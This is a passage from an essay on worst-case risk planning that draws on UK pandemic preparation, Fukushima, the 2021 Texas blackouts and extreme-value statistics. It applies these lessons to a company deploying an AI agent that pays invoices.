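Emergency planning teams are also small. The vice-chair of the Emergency Planning Society told the UK Parliament that a local authority may have only two or three emergency planners and a large hospital trust just one. Three versions of each of the 87 separate risks would make 261 scenarios, far more than such a team could use.

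Planners can cope with some events outside their scenarios because they prepare for consequences that many events share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. Generators bought for a storm also work during a cyber attack. This preparation helps more when the cause is unfamiliar than when the event is larger than planned, since a mortuary with room for one scenario's dead will run out of space if twice as many people die.

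These are good reasons to limit preparation, but weaker reasons to leave the extremes out of the assessment, because including them takes very little effort by comparison. A government could add a pandemic twice as deadly to its register, with a rough probability, and still tell hospitals to plan for the smaller one. Ministers would then know what they had chosen not to prepare for. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes a related separation, in which officials assess the risk and the country's ability to respond with two different methods, and each assessment informs the other.

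The argument from comparison also depends on every department setting its cutoff at about the same probability. If one department's scenario is the worst case in a hundred and another's is the worst in a thousand, the two aren't comparable, even though the matrix makes them look so. More broadly, the 2021 Lords committee found the process biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks, and thought the scores could create false confidence about which risks to put first.

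### Registers with several intensities

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection publishes a dossier on each hazard that outlines three intensities: considerable, major and extreme, so readers can see that the main scenario is not the upper limit. However, the office works out the detailed course of events and the damage only for the major intensity. The dossier describes the extreme event but does not give its probability.

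The British register occasionally does something similar. The 2025 edition has separate entries for larger, medium and smaller attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, with impact scores of 5, 3 and 2. It also separates national and regional power failures. Under the register's rule, a risk gets an additional scenario if that scenario's impacts would be substantially different or would need significantly different planning. A pandemic with twice the deaths would seem to meet both criteria.

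The objection about staff hardly applies to a deployer with one agent, since three levels of loss from the invoice agent, say £20,000, £300,000 and £3 million, fit on half a page. Each level needs an estimate of the probability of a loss at least that large, because an extreme loss described without a probability is easy to ignore.

### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses "reasonable" differently. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other systems matters for agents, which often exchange data with other software.

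Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The risk assessment must cover the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This duty falls on the provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Deployers of high-risk systems have other duties, such as following the provider's instructions, arranging human oversight and monitoring how the system works. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. A deployer can become a provider in law by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

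The UK definition excludes outcomes that are too unlikely, whereas the Act's phrase excludes conduct that nobody could reasonably have expected and sets no limit on how bad the consequences of foreseeable conduct may be. If a provider can foresee that staff will paste confidential files into a system, it can't drop the worst leak from its assessment merely because most leaks are small. But the same article also requires providers to identify "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so a provider could argue that a rare chain of events was neither. Like the UK definition, the Act gives no probability below which something stops being foreseeable.

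These rules probably do not apply to the company with the invoice agent, because the Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use.

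## A worst case of the wrong kind: UK pandemic planning before Covid-19

Before Covid-19, the UK government's worst case for disease was very large. Since 2005 the government had ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk, and by 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is chaired by a retired judge, Baroness Hallett, and has legal powers to obtain documents and testimony. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded instead that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

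The official scenario assumed more deaths than Covid-19 went on to cause in Britain, so it was severe enough. The problem was that it described influenza, and officials used it to represent every other disease that might spread as widely.

### Two scenarios for infectious disease

The national risk assessments had two reasonable worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other emerging disease. "Casualties" here means people harmed but not killed.

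| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other disease: deaths | Other disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the other scenario. There was no entry for a pandemic caused by a new virus other than influenza.

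The figure of 200 deaths is based on SARS, a coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003. In February 2013 an expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, advised the Department of Health on emerging diseases. It called an event of this kind "likely" and "probable", but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department then based its scenario on SARS alone, which Hallett calls a significant error.

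The official guidance may help explain why the figure remained until 2019. According to an extract released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, departments had to base each scenario on suitable background information, such as accurate data or historical precedent. This rule sensibly discourages wild guesses, but it favours scenarios based on past outbreaks such as SARS, because a disease that has not yet appeared has no data or precedent.

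The assessments were also reassuring about a return of SARS. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for it. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, the government did not produce one, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed. The Inquiry received only interim plans from two health agencies, one from 2003 for SARS and one from 2014 for MERS, a related disease. Had the assessments followed the FAA's rule that a control counts only when objective evidence confirms it, the gap would have come to light years earlier.

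The influenza scenario raised the same doubt about likelihood as the current "disease X" entry. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, gave a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic alongside a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% came from the three influenza pandemics of the 20th century, none of which killed anywhere near 750,000 people in Britain.

### One figure before controls, the other after

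The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions about the government's response. The 2019 influenza figure of 820,000 deaths left out all response measures, because their effect would depend on the virus. For other emerging diseases, officials estimated 200 deaths, assuming that basic contact tracing (finding and isolating the people a patient has met) would control the outbreak.

Suppose a company did this with its invoice agent. It might enter £3 million for theft, assuming every payment limit was switched off, and £2,000 for software faults, assuming somebody would spot them at once. It would then conclude that theft was by far the greater danger, even though most of the difference came from its assumptions about its controls.

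A rough calculation shows how much the figure of 200 depended on tracing. In the scenario, about one in eleven of those affected died. If tracing had failed and the disease had reached 1% of the population (about 656,000 people), the same ratio would have given about 60,000 deaths. The ratio might have been quite different in a larger outbreak, but no plausible ratio would bring the total down to 200.

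Both assumptions discouraged work on prevention. Influenza planners assumed mass illness and prepared to cope with it. Those planning for other diseases assumed containment would work, so they never asked what tracing would take if thousands of people fell ill each day. Hancock told the Inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine", and Jeremy Hunt, the previous health secretary, agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

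Whitty's reservation is a good one. Like an access bound, a scenario without countermeasures shows how much harm the controls have to prevent. But someone then has to ask which controls could prevent it, and in Britain people seldom did. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but inconsistently to prevent them. He raised the matter twice more in 2014.

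### Harm from the response

Because the assessments dealt mostly with single emergencies, they missed the damage a government's response can do in a pandemic. Restrictions on daily life shrink the economy, the state borrows to support people who can't work, and it may then have less to spend on health care. In April 2022 a cross-government board on pandemics noted that the assessments still had no full analysis of such restrictions, although lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

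Officials had heard about the general problem before the pandemic. In July 2019, Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote to Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment. He said the assessment's method did not capture links between risks well enough, and Hammond agreed to explore the point. The first cluster of cases in Wuhan came to light that December.

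The effects left out of the planning also fell unevenly. The 2019 influenza assessment had only a short section on vulnerable groups, and officials considered little beyond age and existing illness. Hallett found that they had overlooked poverty and other social conditions, which affect both who dies from a disease and who suffers most under restrictions.

Deployers face a small version of the same problem. Suspending the invoice agent stops correct payments as well as wrong ones, so a worst case that ends when someone switches the agent off leaves out the suppliers who then go unpaid.

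### Testing the argument against a single scenario

The Inquiry's criticism of relying on one scenario comes down to a short argument:

1. Officials choose one scenario to represent a whole class of risk.
2. Departments build their capabilities from that scenario.
3. Other members of the class need different capabilities.
4. So the country is unprepared for those other members, however severe the chosen scenario is.

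Officials almost certainly chose one scenario to cover all pandemics. Their criteria required a scenario to be representative, and they assumed that influenza would be representative enough. The 2016 and 2019 assessments included some planning for variations, but Hallett describes it as very limited.

It is less certain that departments built their capabilities from the scenario. Influenza topped the risk assessments for 14 years, yet the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was out of date by 2020. Hallett lists the weak connection between assessment and planning as a separate flaw, and that flaw partly undercuts the argument. If the scenario at the top of the list led to so little, a coronavirus scenario might have led to another neglected strategy. The evidence supports the narrower claim that listing a scenario at least makes somebody responsible for asking what capabilities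 it would need, and that nobody has a reason to ask for them if the scenario is missing.

The claim that other diseases need different capabilities is partly true. Any severe pandemic calls for hospital beds, mortuary space and clear public information, but other needs depend on how the disease spreads. The UK Government's pandemic strategy of March 2026 distinguishes five main routes: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual contact, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Mosquito control is useless against a respiratory virus. Needs differ even among respiratory viruses. Influenza usually passes from person to person too quickly for contact tracing to do much, while a slower virus gives tracers more time.

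Being ready for the largest event does not guarantee being ready for smaller ones, though planners often assume it does. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review of the 2019 national assessment, found that the official method relied on this assumption and recommends challenging it. Covid-19, for example, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, roughly a quarter of the deaths in the influenza scenario, although lockdowns and vaccines held the number down. It still needed testing and tracing on a scale that nobody had prepared for.

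The same thing can happen to a deployer that plans only for the theft of £3 million. It might get a daily limit from its bank, fraud insurance and a police contact. If the agent instead misreads a new invoice format and underpays 300 suppliers by a few hundred pounds each, the sum is far smaller, but the bank's limit won't stop the error and the insurance won't cover it. The company needs a record of how the agent read each invoice and enough staff to correct 300 accounts, and it wouldn't have arranged either to prepare for a theft.

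### Limited capacity, black swans and hindsight

Hammond told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything. The British system relied on a good risk assessment to identify capabilities, and on adapting them quickly in an emergency. Hammond thought that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that the unit "did not realistically have the capacity".

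This is a reasonable objection to writing several scenarios for every risk in the register, but it is weaker for the one risk that officials had ranked above all others for years. The health department already maintained two disease scenarios, and expanding the one for emerging diseases to pandemic scale would have taken only modest work. In 2022, the government adopted more general disease scenarios.

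Several witnesses and government departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", a term popularised by Nassim Nicholas Taleb. The Inquiry took it to mean a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Hallett rejected the description because SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak, even one on a pandemic scale, foreseeable. That does not mean anyone could have predicted the date or details. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, pointed out that surprises occur however much a government plans, and Hallett accepted that no government can foresee everything.

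Hindsight is a harder problem. Anyone can name the missing scenario after the event, and an inquiry with more than 18,000 relevant documents will probably find a warning about whatever happened. Nobody holds an inquiry into warnings about things that never happened. Experts across the Western world had also advised that influenza was the greatest danger of its kind, and Hallett agrees that it still is.

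The Inquiry's finding is more than hindsight because the committee's caveat about SARS was on record seven years before the pandemic, in the advice that officials used for their scenario. The Inquiry also did not expect officials to have predicted a coronavirus, only to have assessed the broad category of "a novel pathogen with the potential to reach pandemic scale".

### Knowing the worst case and still acting late

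A better scenario would not have been enough. Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, examined the decisions ministers made once the virus had appeared. All four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case it might infect up to 80% of the population and kill a great many people. They still failed to act with urgency, and Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month".

According to Hallett, the evidence suggests that locking down a week earlier than 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the deaths in the first wave. Any such estimate is uncertain, but infections were growing exponentially, so a week made a large difference. Earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

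This was partly because ministers had heard misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. They also had no plan for a lockdown. A minister who knows that 80% of the population may catch a virus still doesn't know how many cases should prompt the first restrictions, or which restrictions to choose, so somebody has to work that out beforehand.

The same failure recurred in late 2021, when the virus was no longer unfamiliar. Advisers had repeatedly identified a variant that escaped immunity as the biggest strategic risk. This was the right kind of worst case and everyone knew about it, yet Hallett found that the governments had no detailed contingency plans for such a variant when Omicron arrived. Omicron turned out to be less severe than it might have been.

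Scenarios still matter, because the Module 1 findings show that actions agreed for influenza were of limited help against a different disease. The Module 2 findings show that even a severe scenario does little good without agreed actions and a point at which to take them. Hallett's lessons from the second report include planning for multiple scenarios and acting quickly and decisively.

### From the 2010 warning to the 2026 register

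In 2010, ten years before Covid-19, Dame Deirdre Hine reported on her official review of the UK's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. As Hallett recounts, Hine was uneasy about reasonable worst-case scenarios because people might mistake them for predictions, when each was only one possibility to plan against. Hallett agreed and recommended several scenarios rather than one, "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case".

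In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of the method behind the national assessment. That September the Academy recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, a study of how risks affect one another, and decisions based more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood. It also proposed a trial of a different method built around preparedness. The Academy says the government carried out many of its recommendations in the next assessment.

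Hallett endorsed the advice to rely less on likelihood, which makes sense where nobody can estimate it well. But the advice would not have helped much with the emerging disease scenario, because officials had limited that scenario to 200 deaths. Ranking risks by impact alone would still have left it far below influenza.

In 2022 the scenario changed to a pandemic with an "unassumed transmission route" and about 840,000 deaths, according to an extract from that year's classified assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). This was an improvement because planners no longer had to assume influenza. But the numbers hardly changed, because the new scenario kept the attack rate and death rate of the 2016 and 2019 influenza scenarios. A disease as deadly as the one in the old SARS-based scenario that spread as widely as the one in the pandemic scenario would kill about three million people,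 and neither scenario covers it.

In her first report, in July 2024, Hallett called for moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios. Her third recommendation was to use a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and to consider prevention, combined emergencies, long-term risks, vulnerable people and the country's actual capabilities.

The UK Government (2025) replied in January 2025 that risk assessment should not rest on one scenario alone, and noted that its guidance already required departments to consider several. It promised to make variations more prominent in the assessment, to state assumptions more clearly, and to try the Academy's alternative method by 2026. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities, which are those useful in many kinds of emergency. That compromise is defensible for hospital beds and mortuary space, but it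 leaves the old problem in place for contact tracing and mosquito control unless departments actually plan for the variations.

Six months later the UK Government (2025) reported that it had begun work on the trial with the Academy and set up expert groups to challenge departments' assumptions. It had also written internal operational plans for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should take charge. The UK Government (2026), in its reply to the Module 2 report, presented these plans as a way to make faster and better decisions in a crisis. They deal with part of what went wrong in February 2020, but a threshold for when the Cabinet Office takes charge doesn't specify what it should then do.

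The 2026 register, published in July, keeps a separate entry for an outbreak smaller than the "disease X" pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease* describes it as a new respiratory virus that jumps from animals to people abroad and causes a regional epidemic. The entry covers influenza viruses, coronaviruses and nipah viruses, so officials no longer sort diseases into large and small outbreaks by virus family. The register still has no scenario between this outbreak's 2,000 cases and the pandemic's roughly 33 million.

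More detailed work is going on below the national level. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that UKHSA's register of health risks has separate scenarios for an influenza pandemic and a new coronavirus. The UK Government says that UKHSA also uses scenarios in which countermeasures have some effect, which would let planners compare an outbreak with and without them.

The government has also tested its preparations. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports on Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and on a new team that challenged the government's assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. That assessment measures the capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so even a tough challenge may miss whatever the scenarios leave out.

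The national assessment still has one reasonable worst case for each risk. A review of its method is considering multiple scenarios, and the Cabinet Office plans to start applying the review's lessons in 2027, six years after the Academy's advice and 17 years after Hine's warning.

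## Worst cases that were too small: Fukushima and the 2021 Texas power cuts

Unlike British planners before Covid-19, who prepared for the wrong disease, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant and the operator of the Texas electricity grid prepared for the right hazards, a tsunami and a winter storm. But the ones that came were much more severe than they had assumed. Both also relied on several safeguards that a single event could disable together.

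### What a design basis is

A design basis is the set of conditions that engineers design a plant to withstand, such as a flood of a stated height. As with a reasonable worst-case scenario, someone has to decide how severe an event to include. But people preparing for a planning scenario can often stretch their arrangements if the event is worse. For example, a hospital with 20% more patients than it planned for can put beds in the corridors. A design basis determines how high a wall is or which floor a generator stands on, and water 20% higher than the wall flows over it. Changing a design basis may also mean rebuilding part of the plant.

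Engineers usually add a safety margin, and its size matters a great deal. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed both exceeded the design basis of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found no sign that the shaking damaged the main safety features, and credits Japan's conservative earthquake design. The plant had no comparable margin against flooding. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, is less sure about the earthquake and argues that the shaking may have caused a small coolant leak in one reactor, which nobody could inspect at the time.

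### How high a wave to expect

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the plant, it assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake reached at a nearby port. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) lists the later estimates.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Wave height |
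|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2007 | Fukushima Prefecture's disaster plan | About 5 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake off the coast | 8.4–10.2 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial: model of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | 2002 method with new sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m |

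In the first of the 2008 trials, the water rose further as it ran inland and reached up to 15.7 metres on the site. The real tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres, according to the IAEA. The main buildings of the four worst-hit reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. Comparing 6.1 metres with 15 exaggerates the error a little, because the first is a height at the shore and the second is a height on land. It is fairer to compare 6.1 metres with the trial's 10.2, and that difference is still enough to determine whether the site floods.

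The official estimates relied heavily on historical records, which contained no large earthquake off that stretch of coast. According to the IAEA, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake there credible, although larger ones had struck Chile and Alaska in similar geological settings in the 1960s. Common practice at the time was to take the largest earthquake on record, increase it, and assume it would strike as close as possible to the site. The designers of the first two reactors did not add that margin.

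TEPCO could have foreseen the flood without foreseeing a magnitude 9 earthquake. Its trial calculation produced about the right depth of water from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, which releases roughly a sixteenth of the energy. The records were also too short. A 2001 study suggested that very large tsunamis hit Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years. At that rate, a plant running for 40 years has a 4–5% chance of being hit by one, and a few centuries of records could easily contain none.

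### Why TEPCO did not act on the higher estimate

TEPCO staff told the National Research Council that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that neither the civil engineers' society nor the government believed a large tsunami could start there, and that nobody had yet located the source of the tsunami of 869. TEPCO therefore asked the society to review its method and expected a new one in 2013.

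Asking for a review was reasonable. If such waves come once in 1,000 years, the chance of one arriving during a four-year study is only about 0.4%. But TEPCO took no precautions while it waited, and the nuclear regulator did not demand any. TEPCO manager Junichi Matsumoto later said "We did not sense any pressure" to deal with the matter promptly, according to the news report *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*.

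The National Research Council found the delay puzzling, because TEPCO had acted quickly on other new information. It raised the plant's seawater pumps when the official tsunami estimate rose. After a 2007 earthquake damaged another of its plants, it built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi. The company evidently could respond to a hazard once official bodies had accepted it or once it had caused damage.

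The parliamentary commission was much harsher, finding that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. TEPCO cited a low probability as grounds for doing nothing, then argued that probabilities were too uncertain to justify action. The commission concluded that the company wanted to avoid interrupting its plants' operation and weakening its position in lawsuits. The regulator had told operators that they didn't need to consider a long loss of power because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification.

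Under such rules, an event can stay excluded indefinitely, because a low estimate of its probability keeps it off the list and any higher estimate needs more research.

### How one flood disabled so many safeguards

Nuclear plants use defence in depth, several levels of protection that are each meant to work if the one before fails. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling. Most of the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi depended on electricity. If the outside supply failed, diesel generators would take over. If the generators failed too, batteries would keep the instruments and controls working for eight hours.

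The earthquake cut the outside power supply. The generators started as intended, but about 50 minutes after the earthquake the tsunami flooded much of the electrical equipment in the basements and the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators. It also flooded the batteries or their connections at three reactors, so operators could no longer read the pressure or water level. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

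This was a common-cause failure. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept working. Three were air-cooled, so they did not depend on the seawater pumps as the others did. All three survived the flood, but two sent their electricity through switchgear in a basement, which did not survive. The equipment that connects safeguards can matter as much as the safeguards.

The third air-cooled generator stood on higher ground beside reactor 6, with its connections intact. Staff used it to cool reactor 6 and, through a cable, reactor 5, and neither melted. These two reactors were easier to save because they had been shut down for some time and produced less heat, but without that generator they too would have been in serious danger.

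The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi but suffered little damage. Its site stood 14.8 metres above sea level, and the tsunami there reached 13 metres. One of its five outside power lines also survived. Onagawa had better defences, but a wave two metres higher would have reached the site, so its survival does not prove that its design basis was high enough.

TEPCO's risk studies could not have revealed the flooding risk at Fukushima Daiichi because they covered one reactor at a time and left out flooding as a common cause of failure. Yet in 1991 a corroded pipe at reactor 1 had leaked water into the room with the emergency power system. The leak was small and harmless compared with a tsunami, but it showed that water could reach that system.

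### The extreme winter that Texas planned for

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Before each winter, it compared expected demand with the generating capacity likely to be available. NERC (2020), which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reported before the winter of 2020–21 that ERCOT expected no reliability issues.

The extreme case ERCOT had considered still left a little power to spare. The table compares it with the figures in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a review led by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and NERC. A megawatt (MW) is very roughly enough for a few hundred homes.

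| | ERCOT's most extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without power cuts) |
| Power station outages | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW on average for over two days |
| Result | 1,352 MW to spare | 20,000 MW of demand cut off at the worst point |

Demand was 14% above the scenario, and outages were more than twice what the scenario assumed. Over 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes linked to the power cuts, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the losses at $80–130 billion.

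The Texas power cuts could have been worse. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 MW of power stations from disconnecting automatically, which might have blacked out the whole grid. They cut off enough customers in time. A planner who now adopts February 2021 as the worst case would still leave out the possibility of a total blackout.

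ERCOT also used "extreme" in a milder sense than most readers would expect. Its demand figure was a 90/10 forecast, a level that demand should exceed in about one winter in ten. Its outage figure was the 95th percentile, so about 5% of outcomes should be worse. Those levels are reasonable for many purposes, but they are not the worst that could happen.

### How cold reached the gas wells and the power stations

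Texas depends heavily on gas for electricity. In February 2021 gas wells froze, and some producers shut theirs to protect the equipment. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average. Households needed more gas for heating at the same time, and many power stations had contracts that did not guarantee them gas when supplies were short.

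The power stations were freezing as well. Across Texas and the neighbouring region, ice and cold directly caused 44% of the outages and other failures, and fuel problems caused 31%. Grid operators then made things worse when they cut off customers to balance supply and demand, because some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied the power stations.

Wind turbine blades also iced up, and ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. One neighbouring grid operator brought in nearly 13,000 MW from areas the storm had missed.

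Many power stations also failed in conditions they should have withstood. FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the station's stated design limit. ERCOT inspected power stations for winter, but did so remotely that year because of Covid-19. Its staff could check whether a station followed its winter plan, but had trouble judging whether the plan was any good. A better forecast alone would not have prevented these failures, because the stations' protection against cold was weaker than its rating.

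### A level set too low and failures that are not independent

In both disasters, planners made two different mistakes. They set the worst case too low, and they treated failures as independent. At Fukushima, they planned for a wave of only 6.1 metres and put so much of the emergency power equipment within reach of the same water that one flood could disable much of it at once.

ERCOT had its own scenario for very low wind, which would take away another 5,279 MW, but it never combined this with extreme demand and extreme outages. If it had, it would have found before the winter began that the spare 1,352 MW became a shortage of 3,927 MW. That is still far below the 20,000 MW it had to cut off. By this rough comparison, most of the difference came from individual scenarios that were too mild.

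The outage level was probably too low partly because planners mistakenly treated breakdowns as independent. In an ordinary winter, power stations mostly break down for separate reasons, so total outages stay within a fairly narrow range. Records from such winters are a poor guide to a week when the same cold affects every station.

Independence makes a very large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose an organisation has three safeguards, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

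$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. If nearly every failure comes from a cause that defeats all three, the chance is nearly one in 100, about ten thousand times higher. Anyone testing the safeguards separately would get the same result in both cases.

Most real systems lie in between. Engineers often use a simple model in which a share $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. If $p$ is the chance that any one safeguard fails and there are $n$ safeguards, then

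$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n.$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Three safeguards all fail | Four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 101 | 1 in 101 |

Even a 1% share of common-cause failures makes the combined failure about a hundred times more likely than if the safeguards failed independently. A fourth safeguard then adds almost no protection, because the common cause defeats it too. The share is also hard to estimate for a new system, and few organisations have enough experience to rule out 1%.

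The invoice agent's safeguards include an approved supplier list, a second model that flags odd invoices and an employee who approves large payments. If all three relied on a supplier record that the agent can edit, they would have a common cause of failure. The telephone check would be separate, provided that the agent cannot change the number.

The two mistakes therefore need different remedies. A higher wall or more spare capacity addresses a level that was set too low, but safeguards that can fail from a common cause need to be separated, for example by putting generators on different floors or using power stations that do not all depend on the same gas wells.

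### Planning for events beyond the design basis

Nuclear engineers now put much more effort into studying what happens after an event exceeds the design basis. They assume the water has come over the wall, work out which equipment would fail, and look for another way to cool the reactor. The IAEA recommends combining this with estimates of how likely each chain of failures is.

The answers often include simple equipment, but staff have to prepare it in advance. At Fukushima, workers connected fire engines to pump water into the reactors. The pumps were too weak to overcome the pressure inside, and the valves for lowering that pressure needed electricity or compressed air, which the plant had lost. The emergency plan relied on having both.

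This kind of preparation can help even when planners predict the wrong cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare to keep reactors cool after large fires or explosions. The National Diet of Japan's commission thought the same measures might have prevented the Fukushima accident, although nobody had designed them for a tsunami.

Japan's new regulations, in force since 2013, require nuclear plants to guard against a single cause disabling all their safety systems, and to reassess hazards including tsunamis, volcanic eruptions, tornadoes and forest fires. In the United States, FERC and NERC recommended that power stations be able to run at a specified temperature based on extreme weather data, allowing for wind and rain or snow. They also recommended that each owner tell the grid operator how much of its capacity it could rely on in the forecast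 cold.

American engineers also design the most dangerous dams around a worst case, the "probable maximum precipitation", which traditionally means the greatest depth of rain physically possible at a place over a given time. Nobody can observe that limit, so engineers estimate it largely from past storms. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies proposed redefining it as the depth of rain with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded, for a specified climate period.

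Under the new definition, a larger storm can happen, and someone has to put a number on "extremely low". Suppose regulators chose 1 in 100,000 a year. One dam would then have about a 0.1% chance of a larger storm in a century. Among 1,000 dams in places with unrelated weather, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such storm in that century. A regulator responsible for all of them should therefore have a plan for one. The storm size that matches the chosen probability is still hard to estimate, because this requires statistical extrapolation far beyond the rainfall records.

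### The objection about cost

Stronger protection can be expensive. The National Research Council accepts that defending Fukushima Daiichi against a 10-metre wave might have required extensive work on the harbour. Spending that much because of a disputed trial calculation would have been hard to justify.

But TEPCO had cheaper options. It could have sealed building entrances, raised generators and batteries, or put some spare equipment on higher ground. The Council cautions that these steps might not have been enough. They could still have reduced the damage and given operators more time to restore power.

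Safety standards also limit the cost by treating events beyond the design basis less strictly. For events within the design basis, engineers use cautious assumptions and build in margins. For worse events, the IAEA's standards let them use their best estimates and count on any equipment that might work, even if it wasn't bought for safety. An operator can therefore prepare for a 15-metre wave without building a wall that high.

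In Texas, the owner of a power station would have had to pay for winter protection, while most of the losses from a blackout fell on other people. If a storm like the one in 2021 came once every 100 years and caused $100 billion in losses, the losses would average $1 billion a year, before counting the deaths. That could justify a lot of insulation, but no single owner would get most of the benefit. FERC and NERC therefore recommended giving owners a way to recover the cost.

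Planners do not always raise their worst case after a costly disaster. S&P Global (2021) reported that ERCOT's most extreme scenario for the winter after the blackout had a peak demand of 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW less than the estimated demand in February 2021. ERCOT had based its forecast on a storm from 2011. Better protection for power stations could justify assuming fewer outages, but it would not reduce the demand for heating.

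## How much risk lies beyond the cut-off: the mathematics of extremes

ERCOT's extreme winter scenario used the 95th percentile of power station outages, but outages in February 2021 were more than twice that level. A planner can tell from a percentile how often outages will exceed it, but not by how much. Stopping at the 95th percentile would make little difference if outages beyond it were usually only a tenth higher.

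Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of observations. Hydrologists and climate scientists applied it to floods and temperatures before insurers took much interest. It helps deployers estimate how much of the expected loss lies beyond a chosen cut-off.

### Losses above a high threshold

Suppose a company records the cost of each incident with its agents, and a statistician picks a high threshold of £100,000. The statistician sets aside every loss below it and subtracts £100,000 from each of the others, so a loss of £130,000 leaves an excess of £30,000. The theory describes the distribution of these excesses. Ignoring the small losses is sensible because one can learn little about the size of a large theft from hundreds of small duplicate payments.

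The usual curve for the excesses is the generalised Pareto distribution. If $X$ is the loss and $u$ the threshold, the chance that a loss already above $u$ exceeds it by more than $x$ is

$$P(X-u>x \mid X>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the scale in pounds. The shape parameter $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) determines how quickly larger excesses become rare.

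| Shape parameter | What the tail is like |
|---|---|
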